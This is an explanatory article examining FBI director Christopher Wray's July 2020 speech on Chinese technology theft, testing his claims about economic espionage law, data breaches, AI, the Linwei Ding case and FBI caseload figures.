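# Christopher Wray's July 2020 Hudson Institute Speech on Chinese Technology Theft

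## What was the speech, and what did Wray argue?

On 7 July 2020 Christopher Wray, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), gave a speech about the Chinese government at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He called Chinese spying the greatest long-term threat to American information and intellectual property, and to the country's "economic vitality". Most of the speech was about the theft of technology from companies and universities, and of personal data from ordinary Americans. Wray also accused Beijing of covertly influencing American officials and of hunting down its critics abroad.

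Wray read a prepared speech, then took questions from Walter Russell Mead, a Hudson fellow, and from viewers by email. Hudson's transcript, Mead and Wray's *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), covers both parts, and it sometimes matters which part a remark came from. For example, Wray's only remark about Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, came in the question session. He mentioned artificial intelligence once, in the prepared speech.

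### Wray, the FBI and the China Initiative

Wray came to the subject as a prosecutor. President George W. Bush nominated him in 2003 to run the Justice Department's criminal division, where he oversaw the sections for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and export control. President Trump made him FBI director in 2017.

The FBI investigates federal crimes and is also the lead agency for counterintelligence inside the United States, the work of finding out what foreign intelligence services are doing there and stopping them. Britain splits these two jobs between its police and MI5. A counterintelligence case is an FBI investigation into suspected foreign intelligence activity. It may end in an arrest, a quiet warning to a company, or no action.

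When Wray spoke, the Justice Department was twenty months into the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage and related offenses. The department had launched it in November 2018, according to *China Initiative Conference* (2020), an announcement of a February 2020 meeting at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In July 2020, the Department of Justice (2020) described the program as led by the National Security Division, with a steering committee that included five regional federal prosecutors and a senior FBI official. Officials were to prioritize trade secret cases, but their goals also covered foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains and unregistered agents of Beijing. The department's original fact sheet also set a goal that bore directly on universities, a strategy on "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as laboratory researchers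 whom China had drawn into passing on technology.

### Economic espionage and trade secret theft

Wray used "economic espionage" loosely, to mean almost any theft of business secrets with a link to China. The term has a narrower meaning in American law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, both of which involve knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

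An engineer who copies an employer's designs and flies to Shenzhen to start a company with them commits trade secret theft. Prosecutors must show that the engineer intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum prison term is ten years. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the engineer intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. The maximum term is then fifteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the benefit can be strategic as well as financial, and need not actually occur. Prosecutors also need special approval to charge economic espionage, but no longer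 need it for trade secret theft.

This element is hard to prove when a company is involved. The Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a page of guidance for prosecutors, warns that state ownership of most of a firm's shares is not enough by itself. The test is whether a foreign government directs the firm's activities in practice. A foreign company that steals on its own account has committed trade secret theft, even if its government finds the result useful.

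An open counterintelligence case shows that the FBI suspects something. A conviction for trade secret theft shows that somebody stole, but tying the theft to a state takes a conviction for economic espionage or equally strong evidence. Convictions don't include thefts the FBI never detected or could not prove in open court.

### One of four speeches

Wray's speech was the second of four that the Trump administration planned as a series. National security adviser Robert O'Brien gave the first, *The Chinese Communist Party's Ideology and Global Ambitions* (2020), in Phoenix on 24 June, and said that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, Attorney General William Barr and Wray would soon speak on the same subject. Barr followed Wray on 16 July in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with a warning to American business, and Pompeo closed the series on 23 July at the Nixon presidential library in California. The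 White House later dated Barr's speech to 17 July, but PBS published an Associated Press report on it, *Barr says U.S. now overly reliant on Chinese goods, services* (2020), on the evening of the 16th.

O'Brien and Pompeo gave different accounts of whose idea the speeches were. In *Trump on China*, a White House collection of the speeches, O'Brien wrote in October 2020 that President Trump had asked the four men to explain China policy to the public. In July, Pompeo had described the speeches as ones "that I asked" the other three to deliver alongside his own, according to the text that the US Department of State (2020) published. Both accounts could be true if Pompeo was passing on the president's wish. Wray openly acknowledged the coordination, citing O'Brien's speech twice and announcing that Barr and Pompeo would speak next.

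The series preceded the November 2020 presidential election. Axios' *O'Brien says China's global influence puts Americans at risk* (2020) described it as reflecting both a campaign theme and a concern that the two parties shared. The USC US-China Institute's *Trump on China* (2020) dates the White House book to 2 November, the day before the vote. The timing is a reason to look closely at Wray's emphasis, since he was the only one of the four speakers whose office is supposed to be independent of politics. It is weaker evidence against his claims, because he had made many of them in February, before the series began.

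### The argument

Wray began by saying that Chinese theft harmed the American people, not just the government or large corporations able to look after themselves. He described it as "one of the largest transfers of wealth in human history". He gave no dollar figure in the prepared speech, and when Mead asked for one, he said that he had no exact number but that every estimate he had seen was "breathtaking".

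He then asked Americans to remember three things, starting with the scale of China's ambition. He said the Communist Party believes it is in a "generational fight" to overtake the United States in economic and technological leadership. Wray found that sobering, but his complaint was about the means. He said the Chinese government steals what it cannot yet make, rather than relying on lawful competition or the free thinking of its own citizens, and then competes against the companies it stole from, "in effect cheating twice over".

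Wray offered little evidence about Chinese intentions. He offered a bit more in his address at the February conference, *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, where he quoted Premier Li Keqiang's admission the year before that China's capacity for innovation was "not strong" and that it was weak in core technologies. That supports the idea that Beijing felt it needed foreign technology, but it does not show a plan to become "the world's only superpower by any means necessary", as Wray put it in July.

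Wray spent most of the speech on the range of methods China uses. He said Chinese actors hack into networks, corrupt trusted insiders and sometimes physically steal things. The actors he listed included intelligence services, state-owned enterprises, "ostensibly private companies" and "certain kinds of graduate students and researchers". He also cited talent programs, through which the Chinese state pays scientists abroad to work in or with China, and the hackers behind several huge thefts of personal data. In one case he described, a Chinese intelligence officer posed as a headhunter on a social media site and offered an American military intelligence specialist good money for "consulting". The American reported the approach.

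These are very different acts. A soldier who breaks into a credit agency's computers is plainly working for the state. A professor who hides a Chinese salary may be greedy or careless about forms, and may have passed on nothing secret. Wray's argument depends on all of them "working on their behalf", meaning Beijing's. In court, prosecutors must prove something close to that to establish economic espionage rather than ordinary theft, but in a speech Wray could simply assert it about all of them.

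He then turned from theft to what the FBI calls malign foreign influence, meaning covert, criminal or coercive attempts to sway policy or public debate, unlike the open lobbying that every embassy does. His main example was an American official, perhaps a governor or a member of Congress, who plans a trip to Taiwan. Beijing objects because the visit might seem to treat Taiwan as independent. Chinese diplomats might first openly threaten to withhold a manufacturing license from a company in the official's home state. If that fails, China looks for the people the official trusts most and tries to get them to advise against the trip, though they may not know that the idea came from China.

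This is a clear and plausible account of how such pressure could work, but it is hypothetical. Wray named no official or company. The closest he came to a real case was an unnamed state senator who had recently been asked to introduce a resolution supporting China's handling of COVID-19.

Wray also described Fox Hunt, a campaign that Xi Jinping has led since 2014 to bring back Chinese nationals living abroad. Beijing calls it anti-corruption work, but Wray said it pursues political rivals, dissidents and critics, with hundreds of targets in the United States, many of them citizens or green card holders. When Chinese agents could not find one target, he said, they sent an emissary to tell the target's family in America that the target could either return to China promptly or commit suicide. In the question session, he added that Fox Hunt teams bypass the established ways for police forces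 to cooperate across borders, which he said "exposes" the campaign's real aim of suppressing dissent.

That inference is a little hasty. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Chinese police might well avoid official channels even when pursuing a real embezzler, and a person can be both corrupt and a critic of Xi. But if the threats happened as Wray described, they were coercion on American soil, whatever the target did in China.

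His last point was that China has a closed system but exploits the openness of other societies, where Chinese firms and researchers get the same access as everyone else. Americans take for granted a line between government and party, between civilian and military work, and between the state and private business. In China, Wray said, those lines are blurry or hardly exist. The state owns many of the large companies outright. Chinese law lets the government demand information from the others, and companies of any real size must have Communist Party cells.

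Wray used Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, as his example. He argued that the company could collect any American data its equipment carried, and that Chinese law would leave it "no choice" but to hand the data over if Beijing asked. He gave no instance of this happening. He was less careful about the criminal charges against Huawei. Federal prosecutors had accused it of racketeering conspiracy that February, and no court had yet tried the charges. Wray first described Huawei's thefts "as alleged in the indictment", but a sentence later he called the company "a serial intellectual property thief", and soon after that he spoke of its "repeated criminal behavior".

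### The remedy and its limits

Wray called for a "whole-of-society response". He argued that because Beijing uses every tool and every sector, the United States must do the same, and the FBI cannot manage it alone. The bureau would keep investigating and making arrests, and public indictments would show industry how the thefts work and help win allies' support. Companies and universities would protect themselves with information from the government. In the question session, he said that all 56 FBI field offices had staff to deal with local businesses and universities, and he stressed that these institutions decided for themselves whether to end a relationship with a Chinese partner. He did not ask for any particular new law. His only suggestions for individuals worried about stolen data were to change passwords often and monitor their credit history, which offer little protection against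 a foreign army's hackers.

Wray qualified his argument early in the speech and again at the end. "This is not about the Chinese people," he said, and "certainly not about Chinese Americans." When he spoke of the threat from China, he meant the government and the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted the United States to keep doing business with China and to keep receiving Chinese students and researchers, more than 100,000 of whom came each year.

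Wray's distinction is hard to apply. He listed "certain kinds" of students and researchers among the people Beijing uses, but he never said which kinds, or how an FBI agent or a university dean could recognize them without treating every Chinese scientist as a suspect.

### What was new in July

Wray promised more detail on the Chinese threat than the FBI had ever given in an open forum. Some of the detail was new, but he had made the same overall argument five months earlier, on 6 February. He opened that speech with almost the same sentence about the greatest long-term threat and made the same three points, though he discussed China's methods before its ambition. He also proposed the same "whole-of-society" remedy and gave the same assurances about Chinese Americans, students and trade.

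In July, Wray added Fox Hunt, the Taiwan example, the remark about artificial intelligence, the attempts to steal COVID-19 research, and two statistics: a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, and a 1,300 percent rise in economic espionage cases linked to China over a decade. Recent events explain some of the additions. The pandemic had barely reached the United States in early February, and prosecutors announced charges against Chinese soldiers over the hacking of Equifax, a credit agency, four days after his February speech. But Fox Hunt dated from 2014, and two of the other data thefts he described were at least five years old, so he could have used them in February but did not.

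The more likely reason is that the audiences differed. In February Wray was talking to companies and universities, and he advised them to look closely at joint ventures before signing, check the foreign nationals who work on campus, and demand reciprocity from partner institutions abroad. He also told them that Beijing mixes lawful means, such as investments and corporate acquisitions, with unlawful ones. In the prepared speech in July, which was for the general public, he left out acquisitions and nearly all of the practical advice, and moved stolen personal data to the front.

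## What did he say about Made in China 2025, stolen data and AI?

Made in China 2025 is an industrial plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in May 2015. Its drafters wanted Chinese manufacturers to move from cheap assembly into advanced products and to rely less on foreign suppliers. By 2025, they hoped, Chinese firms would make 70 percent of the core components and key materials that the country's factories used. The plan has ten priority sectors:

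1. information technology, including chips and telecommunications equipment
2. computer-controlled machine tools and robots
3. aerospace
4. marine engineering equipment and high-tech ships
5. advanced rail equipment
6. energy-saving and new-energy vehicles
7. electric power equipment
8. agricultural machinery
9. new materials
10. biomedicine and advanced medical devices

Made in China 2025 alarmed foreign governments, which expected China to subsidize its own firms heavily and pressure foreign ones to hand over technology. By 2019 Chinese leaders had mostly stopped mentioning the plan in public, though they kept its aims.

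In the question session, Mead asked whether Chinese spies seemed to have priorities. Wray pointed to China's five-year plans and Made in China 2025, and said the sectors in them showed a "probably less than coincidental correlation" with the thefts he had described. His examples in the transcript by Mead and Wray were aviation, healthcare, robotics and sometimes agriculture. He said that after a company or institute announced promising pandemic research, the FBI would sometimes see hacking attempts from China almost the next day.

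### Do the thefts match the plan?

Most of the technologies in the prepared speech fit the list. Wray did not say what the thief took from the Oklahoma petroleum company, but the secrets concerned batteries.

| Technology in the speech | Closest sector in the plan | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Battery technology (the Oklahoma case) | Power equipment, new-energy vehicles or new materials | Good |
| Syntactic foam for submarines | Marine engineering or new materials | Good |
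| Wireless devices | Information technology | Good |
| Wind turbines | Power equipment | Good |
| COVID-19 research | Biomedicine | Good |
| Rice and corn seeds | Agricultural machinery | Poor |
| Military equipment | Several | Too vague to judge |

The seeds are the clearest example of a theft that falls outside Made in China 2025, because the plan's farming sector covers tractors and harvesters. Wray also mentioned the five-year plans, which do include agriculture, but they cover nearly the whole economy, so almost any theft would match them.

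Made in China 2025 has a milder version of the same problem. Its ten sectors include most of advanced manufacturing, and a heading like "new materials" can cover a great deal. If nine tenths of the industrial secrets worth stealing in America belonged to these sectors, a thief who picked targets at random would match the plan nine times out of ten. Wray chose his own cases, and he did not show that thieves targeted the plan's sectors more often than chance would predict or that their targets changed after 2015. He would have needed to show at least one of these to establish that the plan guides the thieves.

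The dates are also a problem for Wray's argument. Prosecutors had indicted the engineer in the wireless case before the State Council published the plan, and the best-known thefts of wind turbine software and corn seeds took place in 2011 and 2012, so the plan cannot have prompted any of these thefts. The dates still allow a more modest reading, that Chinese officials and companies had wanted certain technologies for years, some people stole them, and the government included many of the same technologies in its 2015 plan.

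For some of the sectors Wray named, including aviation, there is better evidence of theft than a matching exercise can give. In October 2019 CrowdStrike, an American security company, described years of hacking against firms that supplied parts for the C919, China's new airliner, and traced it to the Jiangsu bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted an officer from that bureau, Xu Yanjun, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation.

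Other evidence is more mixed. Two weeks after the speech, prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long series of thefts, some of them for the Ministry of State Security, and said the pair had looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. That fits what Wray said about healthcare, but the alleged victims also included video game makers, which don't clearly fit any of the ten sectors. Wray gave no robotics case. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, named AI, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced weapons as targets in June 2026. His list only partly overlaps with Wray's, and it too is an official's judgment rather than a count.

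The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged in April 2025 that Made in China 2025 had largely worked. Chinese firms had come to dominate shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars, but had fallen short in aerospace, where the C919 airliner still depended on Western parts. Aviation is also the sector with the strongest public evidence of Chinese spying. Stolen designs may have saved Chinese engineers time, but they did not give China an independent aircraft industry.

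### Who took the personal data?

In the prepared speech, Wray described three thefts of personal data: data on 150 million people from Equifax, data on 80 million from the health insurer Anthem, and more than 21 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's staff files. His figures closely match those of the organizations themselves. Equifax reported that about 147 million people were affected and Anthem just under 79 million, and the Office of Personnel Management found that hackers had taken the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people from its background-check files.

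Wray blamed China for all three in the same confident tone, although the public evidence differed a good deal.

The evidence was strongest for Equifax. In February 2020, prosecutors charged the four Chinese soldiers by name and described how the hackers got in through a flaw in the company's website and hid their tracks by routing traffic through servers in nearly 20 countries. Beijing denied this account, and no court has tested it because the four men have not stood trial. Still, prosecutors rarely name individual soldiers without a good deal of evidence.

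The evidence linking the Anthem hack to the Chinese state was much weaker. In May 2019 prosecutors charged a Chinese man and an unnamed accomplice as members of a hacking group based in China, but did not allege that the group worked for the government. Investigators for American state insurance regulators had earlier concluded, with only medium confidence, that the attacker was acting for a foreign government, which they did not name. Wray attributed the hack to "China's hackers", which listeners would have understood to mean the state.

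The claim that China stole the personnel office's data rested on the word of intelligence officials. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015, and by 2020 members of the Trump administration were blaming Beijing outright. Beijing said the thieves were ordinary criminals and that it had arrested some of them. When Wray spoke, American prosecutors had not charged anyone with the theft itself. The attribution is plausible, partly because criminals would have tried to sell files like these, but the public could not check it.

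Wray said an American adult was "more likely than not" to have had personal data stolen by China. The figures support this. The 150 million people in the Equifax files equal 58 percent of the roughly 258 million adults counted in the 2020 census. For the share to drop below half, about 21 million of those people would have to be children, have since died or live abroad, which is unlikely because Equifax keeps records on borrowers.

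However, the claim depends almost entirely on the Equifax theft. Even if nobody was affected by both of the other two thefts, they add up to 101 million people, or 39 percent of adults. Anyone who doubts the untried charges against the four soldiers therefore has no reason to accept Wray's "more likely than not".

### Could the stolen data help build AI?

Wray then gave two reasons why China was doing this. The first was that China had made it a priority to become a world leader in AI, and that such thefts "feed right into China's development of artificial intelligence tools". He did not say that China was stealing AI technology. The stolen technologies he listed ranged from military equipment to corn seeds and included no AI software or AI chips.

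Wray was right that AI was a priority for China. In July 2017 the State Council had published a separate plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Attorney General Barr had already said in February 2020, when he announced the Equifax charges, that these thefts "can feed" the development of AI tools. Wray made the same claim five months later without the "can". Neither man gave an example of a Chinese AI system built with the data.

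Most of the data stolen from Equifax was names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, which identify people but reveal little about them. Machine learning systems find patterns in large numbers of examples, so any big collection of data can be used to train one in a loose sense, but a chatbot or an image recognition system would gain almost nothing from 150 million of these records. Medical records would have been far more valuable, for example for training software to predict disease, but Anthem said it had found no sign that the hackers took any.

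The background-check files are more detailed, because applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. A spy agency could in principle train a model on people who had accepted or refused a recruiter's approach, then use it to score everyone else. The agency would need its own records of those approaches, since the stolen files do not contain them.

A simpler use is to join the three collections. Software can match a person's records even when names or addresses differ, and a Social Security number makes this much easier. The Equifax data would be useful because it consists of identifiers. An analyst could then search the combined file for, for example, officials with large debts and family in China. AI would speed this up, although much of it is ordinary database work.

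Wray's other reason was that the data was "of obvious value" for finding people to target for secret intelligence gathering. He presented this as a separate danger that compounded the first, but the two overlap, because the most plausible AI use of the records is to help spies choose their targets. This was the better of his two reasons, since it doesn't depend on a theory about how AI develops, and the personnel office's files were close to a directory of Americans with access to secrets.

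But Wray's example did not show stolen records being used this way, because he did not say they had led the fake headhunter to his American target.

In December 2020 *Foreign Policy* magazine published better evidence that China was using stolen data than anything Wray had offered. Citing current and former American officials, it reported that Chinese intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in Africa and Europe. The officials believed that the Chinese had probably done this by combing through stolen data, including the personnel files, and that Chinese technology companies had helped the spy agencies process such data. These were anonymous accounts of classified judgments, and they concerned unmasking spies rather than recruiting them.

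Officials and experts were still making the AI claim in 2026, in broader terms. That April, Congress's advisory commission on China held a hearing on the subject (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). Joseph Lin, who runs a technology company, told the commissioners that China had a state-directed program to convert data into several kinds of advantage, including progress in AI (Lin, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2026). His claim covered data of all sorts, of which stolen credit files are a small part.

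A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) focused on other sources. It concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI relied on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. If that is right, Chinese developers get much of what they need by using American products and buying from American companies, and Wray was worried about the wrong data where AI was concerned.

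### From stolen data to stolen AI

Wray's warnings changed over the next few years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, he said that China had built its AI program on huge amounts of stolen intellectual property and data. That October, at a meeting of allied intelligence chiefs in California, he worried that AI would help China exploit the data it already had and make its hackers more effective. At Hudson, he had not described AI as something China could build with stolen technology or as a tool for further theft.

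Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019 and began copying confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models, and some were chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In 2023 Ding founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he planned to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs and had applied to a Chinese government talent program, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

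In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. It looked like the case Wray would have wanted, because it involved an insider, a talent program and AI secrets, and the jury accepted the link to Beijing.

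On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the seven economic espionage counts because the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. At most, Chhabria said, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called it a rare trial in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

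Before the trial, Ding argued that he could not face espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria rejected this because the law does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors only had to prove what was in Ding's mind, and Chhabria found that they had not. That finding is debatable, since a government usually benefits from what it buys, and a man who hopes to sell to one presumably knows that.

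The seven convictions for trade secret theft still stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, far below the legal maximum, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the economic espionage verdicts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

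In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a startup incubator that had invested in it, and on three firms linked to the incubator. It used a 2022 law against trade secret theft that does not require proof that a foreign government was involved. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

Between the verdict and the acquittal, the House Intelligence Committee discussed the danger to American AI companies at a hearing on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that a Chinese spy agency choosing its targets today would look at the companies that build the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, President Trump's former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn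 resources away. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, agreed that private companies had become much more important targets. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports all three statements. The speakers explained why China would want to spy on the labs, but none of them described a new case or showed how much spying China does.

David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, gave the same committee a more detailed account in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He saw three main threats to the labs: hackers, insiders, and "distillation", in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. His example of an insider was Ding, and he cited the economic espionage verdict that Chhabria later overturned. On distillation, he cited a White House statement from April that foreign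 entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale.

Distillation doesn't closely match the kinds of theft Wray described in 2020. It requires no break-in or corrupt employee, only accounts that hide who is behind them. Feith proposed defenses including stricter identity checks, limits on use and faster ways to cut off suspicious customers. The labs would have to do most of that work themselves.

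## Do the case numbers and the named cases bear him out?

In the prepared speech, Wray backed up his account of Chinese theft with four figures and seven named scientists. The figures, as they stand in the transcript by Mead and Wray, were:

- a new China-related counterintelligence case "about every 10 hours"
- "almost half" of the FBI's nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases related to China
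- more than a thousand investigations into actual or attempted theft of American technology
- a rise of about 1,300 percent over a decade in economic espionage cases linked to China

The FBI has not published the data behind these figures, so outsiders can only check whether the figures are consistent with each other and how they compare with the charges prosecutors brought.

### The caseload

One new case every ten hours is 876 a year, and almost half of nearly 5,000 is roughly 2,400 open cases. If the FBI was closing cases as fast as it opened them, the average case stayed open for about 2.7 years (2,400 divided by 876). If it had opened fewer cases in earlier years, it must have kept them open longer to reach the same total. Either way, the length is believable for investigations that can involve surveillance and foreign records. The total is also consistent with Wray's statement that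 the China cases consisted of over a thousand about technology theft and over a thousand of other kinds.

The total seems to have been fairly steady. Wray told the Senate in July 2019 that the FBI had nearly 1,000 theft investigations open, almost all of them leading back to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *FBI has 1,000 investigations into Chinese intellectual property theft*. A year later, at Hudson, he said there were just over a thousand. He gave the total for all China cases as more than 2,000 in a June 2020 interview reported by Axios (2020), and again that September in testimony covered by The Washington Times (2020). That total could have changed by a few hundred and still been "more than 2,000". But if the FBI was opening 876 cases a year and the total hardly changed, it was also closing hundreds a year, which Wray did not mention. People who hear "every 10 hours"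 will probably assume that the number of open cases keeps growing.

In January 2022 Wray said the FBI was opening a case "about every 12 hours or so", in remarks quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). That is about 730 a year, a sixth fewer than his 2020 speech implied. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, called the change a mild improvement, but it could equally reflect rounding or a shortage of agents.

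In the same speech Wray said that "over 2,000" investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal American information and technology. By his account at Hudson, only about half of the China cases involved technology theft. It is more likely that he was describing the same caseload more loosely than that theft investigations had doubled in eighteen months while the other kinds almost disappeared.

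### The 1,300 percent rise

A rise of 1,300 percent means that the number became fourteen times as large. If Wray was referring to the thousand theft investigations, the FBI had about 70 of them a decade earlier, and the number grew by about 30 percent a year. But he may have been counting something else, and he never gave the starting number or said what qualified as an "economic espionage case". In the June interview he had applied the percentage to investigations, not charges. According to Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* (2021), he repeated both the 1,300 percent and the ten hours to a Senate committee in April 2021, but said the rise had taken place over "the last several years". The FBI had probably calculated the percentage once and not updated it.

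Prosecutions grew much more slowly. *Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown* (Hsu and Nakashima, 2019) reports that federal prosecutors brought 22 cases under the Economic Espionage Act between 2013 and April 2019, more than twice as many as in the previous seven years. These figures include thefts on behalf of any country or none, and the years don't match Wray's decade exactly, but the increase is still far smaller than fourteenfold.

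Part of the difference may be that spies are harder to charge than to suspect. But the number of investigations also depends on how hard the FBI looks. If it moves a hundred agents from terrorism to Chinese theft, it will open more cases even if theft has not increased. The rise that Wray treated as a measure of the threat therefore at least partly reflects the FBI's own priorities.

His view that China is the main culprit has better support. The Justice Department (2020) said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, the economists Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies, including hacks that never reached a court, and attributed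 129 of them, or 79 percent, to China.

In a study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, the lawyer Andrew Kim found that just under half of the defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020 were accused of stealing for China's benefit, MIT Technology Review reported. His figure is lower partly because it covers years when American officials worried more about France and includes ordinary trade secret theft. Kim also found that defendants of Chinese heritage were significantly less likely than others to be convicted, as one would expect if prosecutors were bringing weaker cases against them.

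### From investigations to charges

By 2021 the Justice Department had brought over 70 cases under the China Initiative, according to Kao and Tadepalli. At the rate Wray gave, the FBI would have opened about 2,600 China-related cases in the program's first three years, so prosecutors brought about three cases for every hundred the FBI opened.

A counterintelligence case need not end in an arrest, so this figure is not a failure rate. Many suspects are in China, beyond the reach of US law enforcement, and some prosecutions come years after the investigation begins. But an open investigation does not establish that a theft took place, so the thousand investigations cannot be treated as a count of thefts.

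Many of the charges were not for theft either. In September 2021, *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* reported figures that the Los Angeles Times had obtained from the Justice Department. Since November 2018, prosecutors had brought 16 cases involving economic espionage or trade secret theft and won four convictions or guilty pleas. They had also charged 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, but had presented no evidence of espionage or stolen intellectual property in those four cases. Some of the other cases were still open, so the final conviction rate would be higher.

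### Can one theft stand for a thousand?

Wray gave no total for American losses, but in the question session he suggested a way to imagine one. He said that Hongjin Tan, a battery scientist in Oklahoma, had stolen "$1 billion worth of trade secrets" from a single company, and that Mead could "extrapolate that across the thousand or so investigations". That would come to a trillion dollars, about a twentieth of annual US GDP.

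The $1 billion figure originally referred to the value of a product. When prosecutors charged Tan, the assistant attorney general for national security described the secrets as "related to a product worth more than $1 billion" (the Justice Department's *Chinese National Charged with Committing Theft of Trade Secrets*). The FBI's affidavit put the product's worth to Tan's employer at between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese citizen charged with trade secrets theft in Oklahoma*. Other officials, including Wray, applied the figure to the secrets themselves.

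Mead had asked about something else, the damage to American business. When someone copies a company's files, the company still has its product and loses sales only if a competitor uses the files. FBI agents found a hard drive at Tan's home containing files he had taken, but prosecutors did not say that he had passed any of them on. The judge ordered him to pay his former employer $150,000, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Worth $1 Billion*. That is surely less than the secrets were worth, but probably closer to the harm the company had suffered by then.

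Even if Tan had cost his employer a billion dollars, one very large theft would be weak evidence of the average loss per case. Wray's thousand investigations included failed attempts and presumably some mistaken suspicions.

Kao and Tadepalli provide better evidence on losses. They matched the known incidents to companies with public accounts and compared each victim with other firms in the same narrow industry, before and after the spying began. The victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 percent lower within five years if the thief delivered the information. They found no such fall when the attempt failed, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. The fall in revenue came entirely from the half of the cases in which the companies had claimed the most damage.

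If that is right, successful espionage does serious harm, as Wray said, but the harm varies far too much to estimate the total by multiplying one case's harm by a thousand. Tan's theft looks more like a failed attempt than a successful one by their definition. Their sample contains only publicly known thefts, which may differ from the rest. Undetected thefts would add to the total.

Their results also bear on Wray's claim that Chinese theft was a "transfer of wealth". Ten years after a first theft in an industry, American exports in that industry had fallen by about 60 percent, but Chinese exports had not risen overall, so China did not gain as much as America lost. The finding about China is less certain, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spies had failed, and because export figures leave out what Chinese companies sold at home using stolen technology.

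### How talent programs work

China launched Thousand Talents in 2008 to recruit leading scientists and entrepreneurs to work in China, and over 7,000 people had taken part by 2018. They included both Chinese nationals working abroad and foreigners. Some moved to China, while others kept their jobs abroad and worked in China part-time.

The contract of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist and one of the seven scientists Wray named, shows what a program could offer. It ran for three years and entitled him to a salary of up to $50,000 a month, living expenses of up to $150,000 and about $1.5 million for joint research at a Chinese university, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023). In return, scientists with such contracts commonly train students, publish under the Chinese university's name and apply for patents in China. Scientists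 who want to start a company can be rewarded with investment in it.

None of this is theft. Universities in many countries pay foreign professors for part-time work, and much academic research is published in journals anyone can read. A participant breaks the law by taking an employer's trade secrets, exporting controlled technology without a license, or lying about the arrangement to tax authorities or a research funding agency. The Trump administration noted in a November 2020 report that taking part was not necessarily illegal, according to ASBMB, the American biochemists' society.

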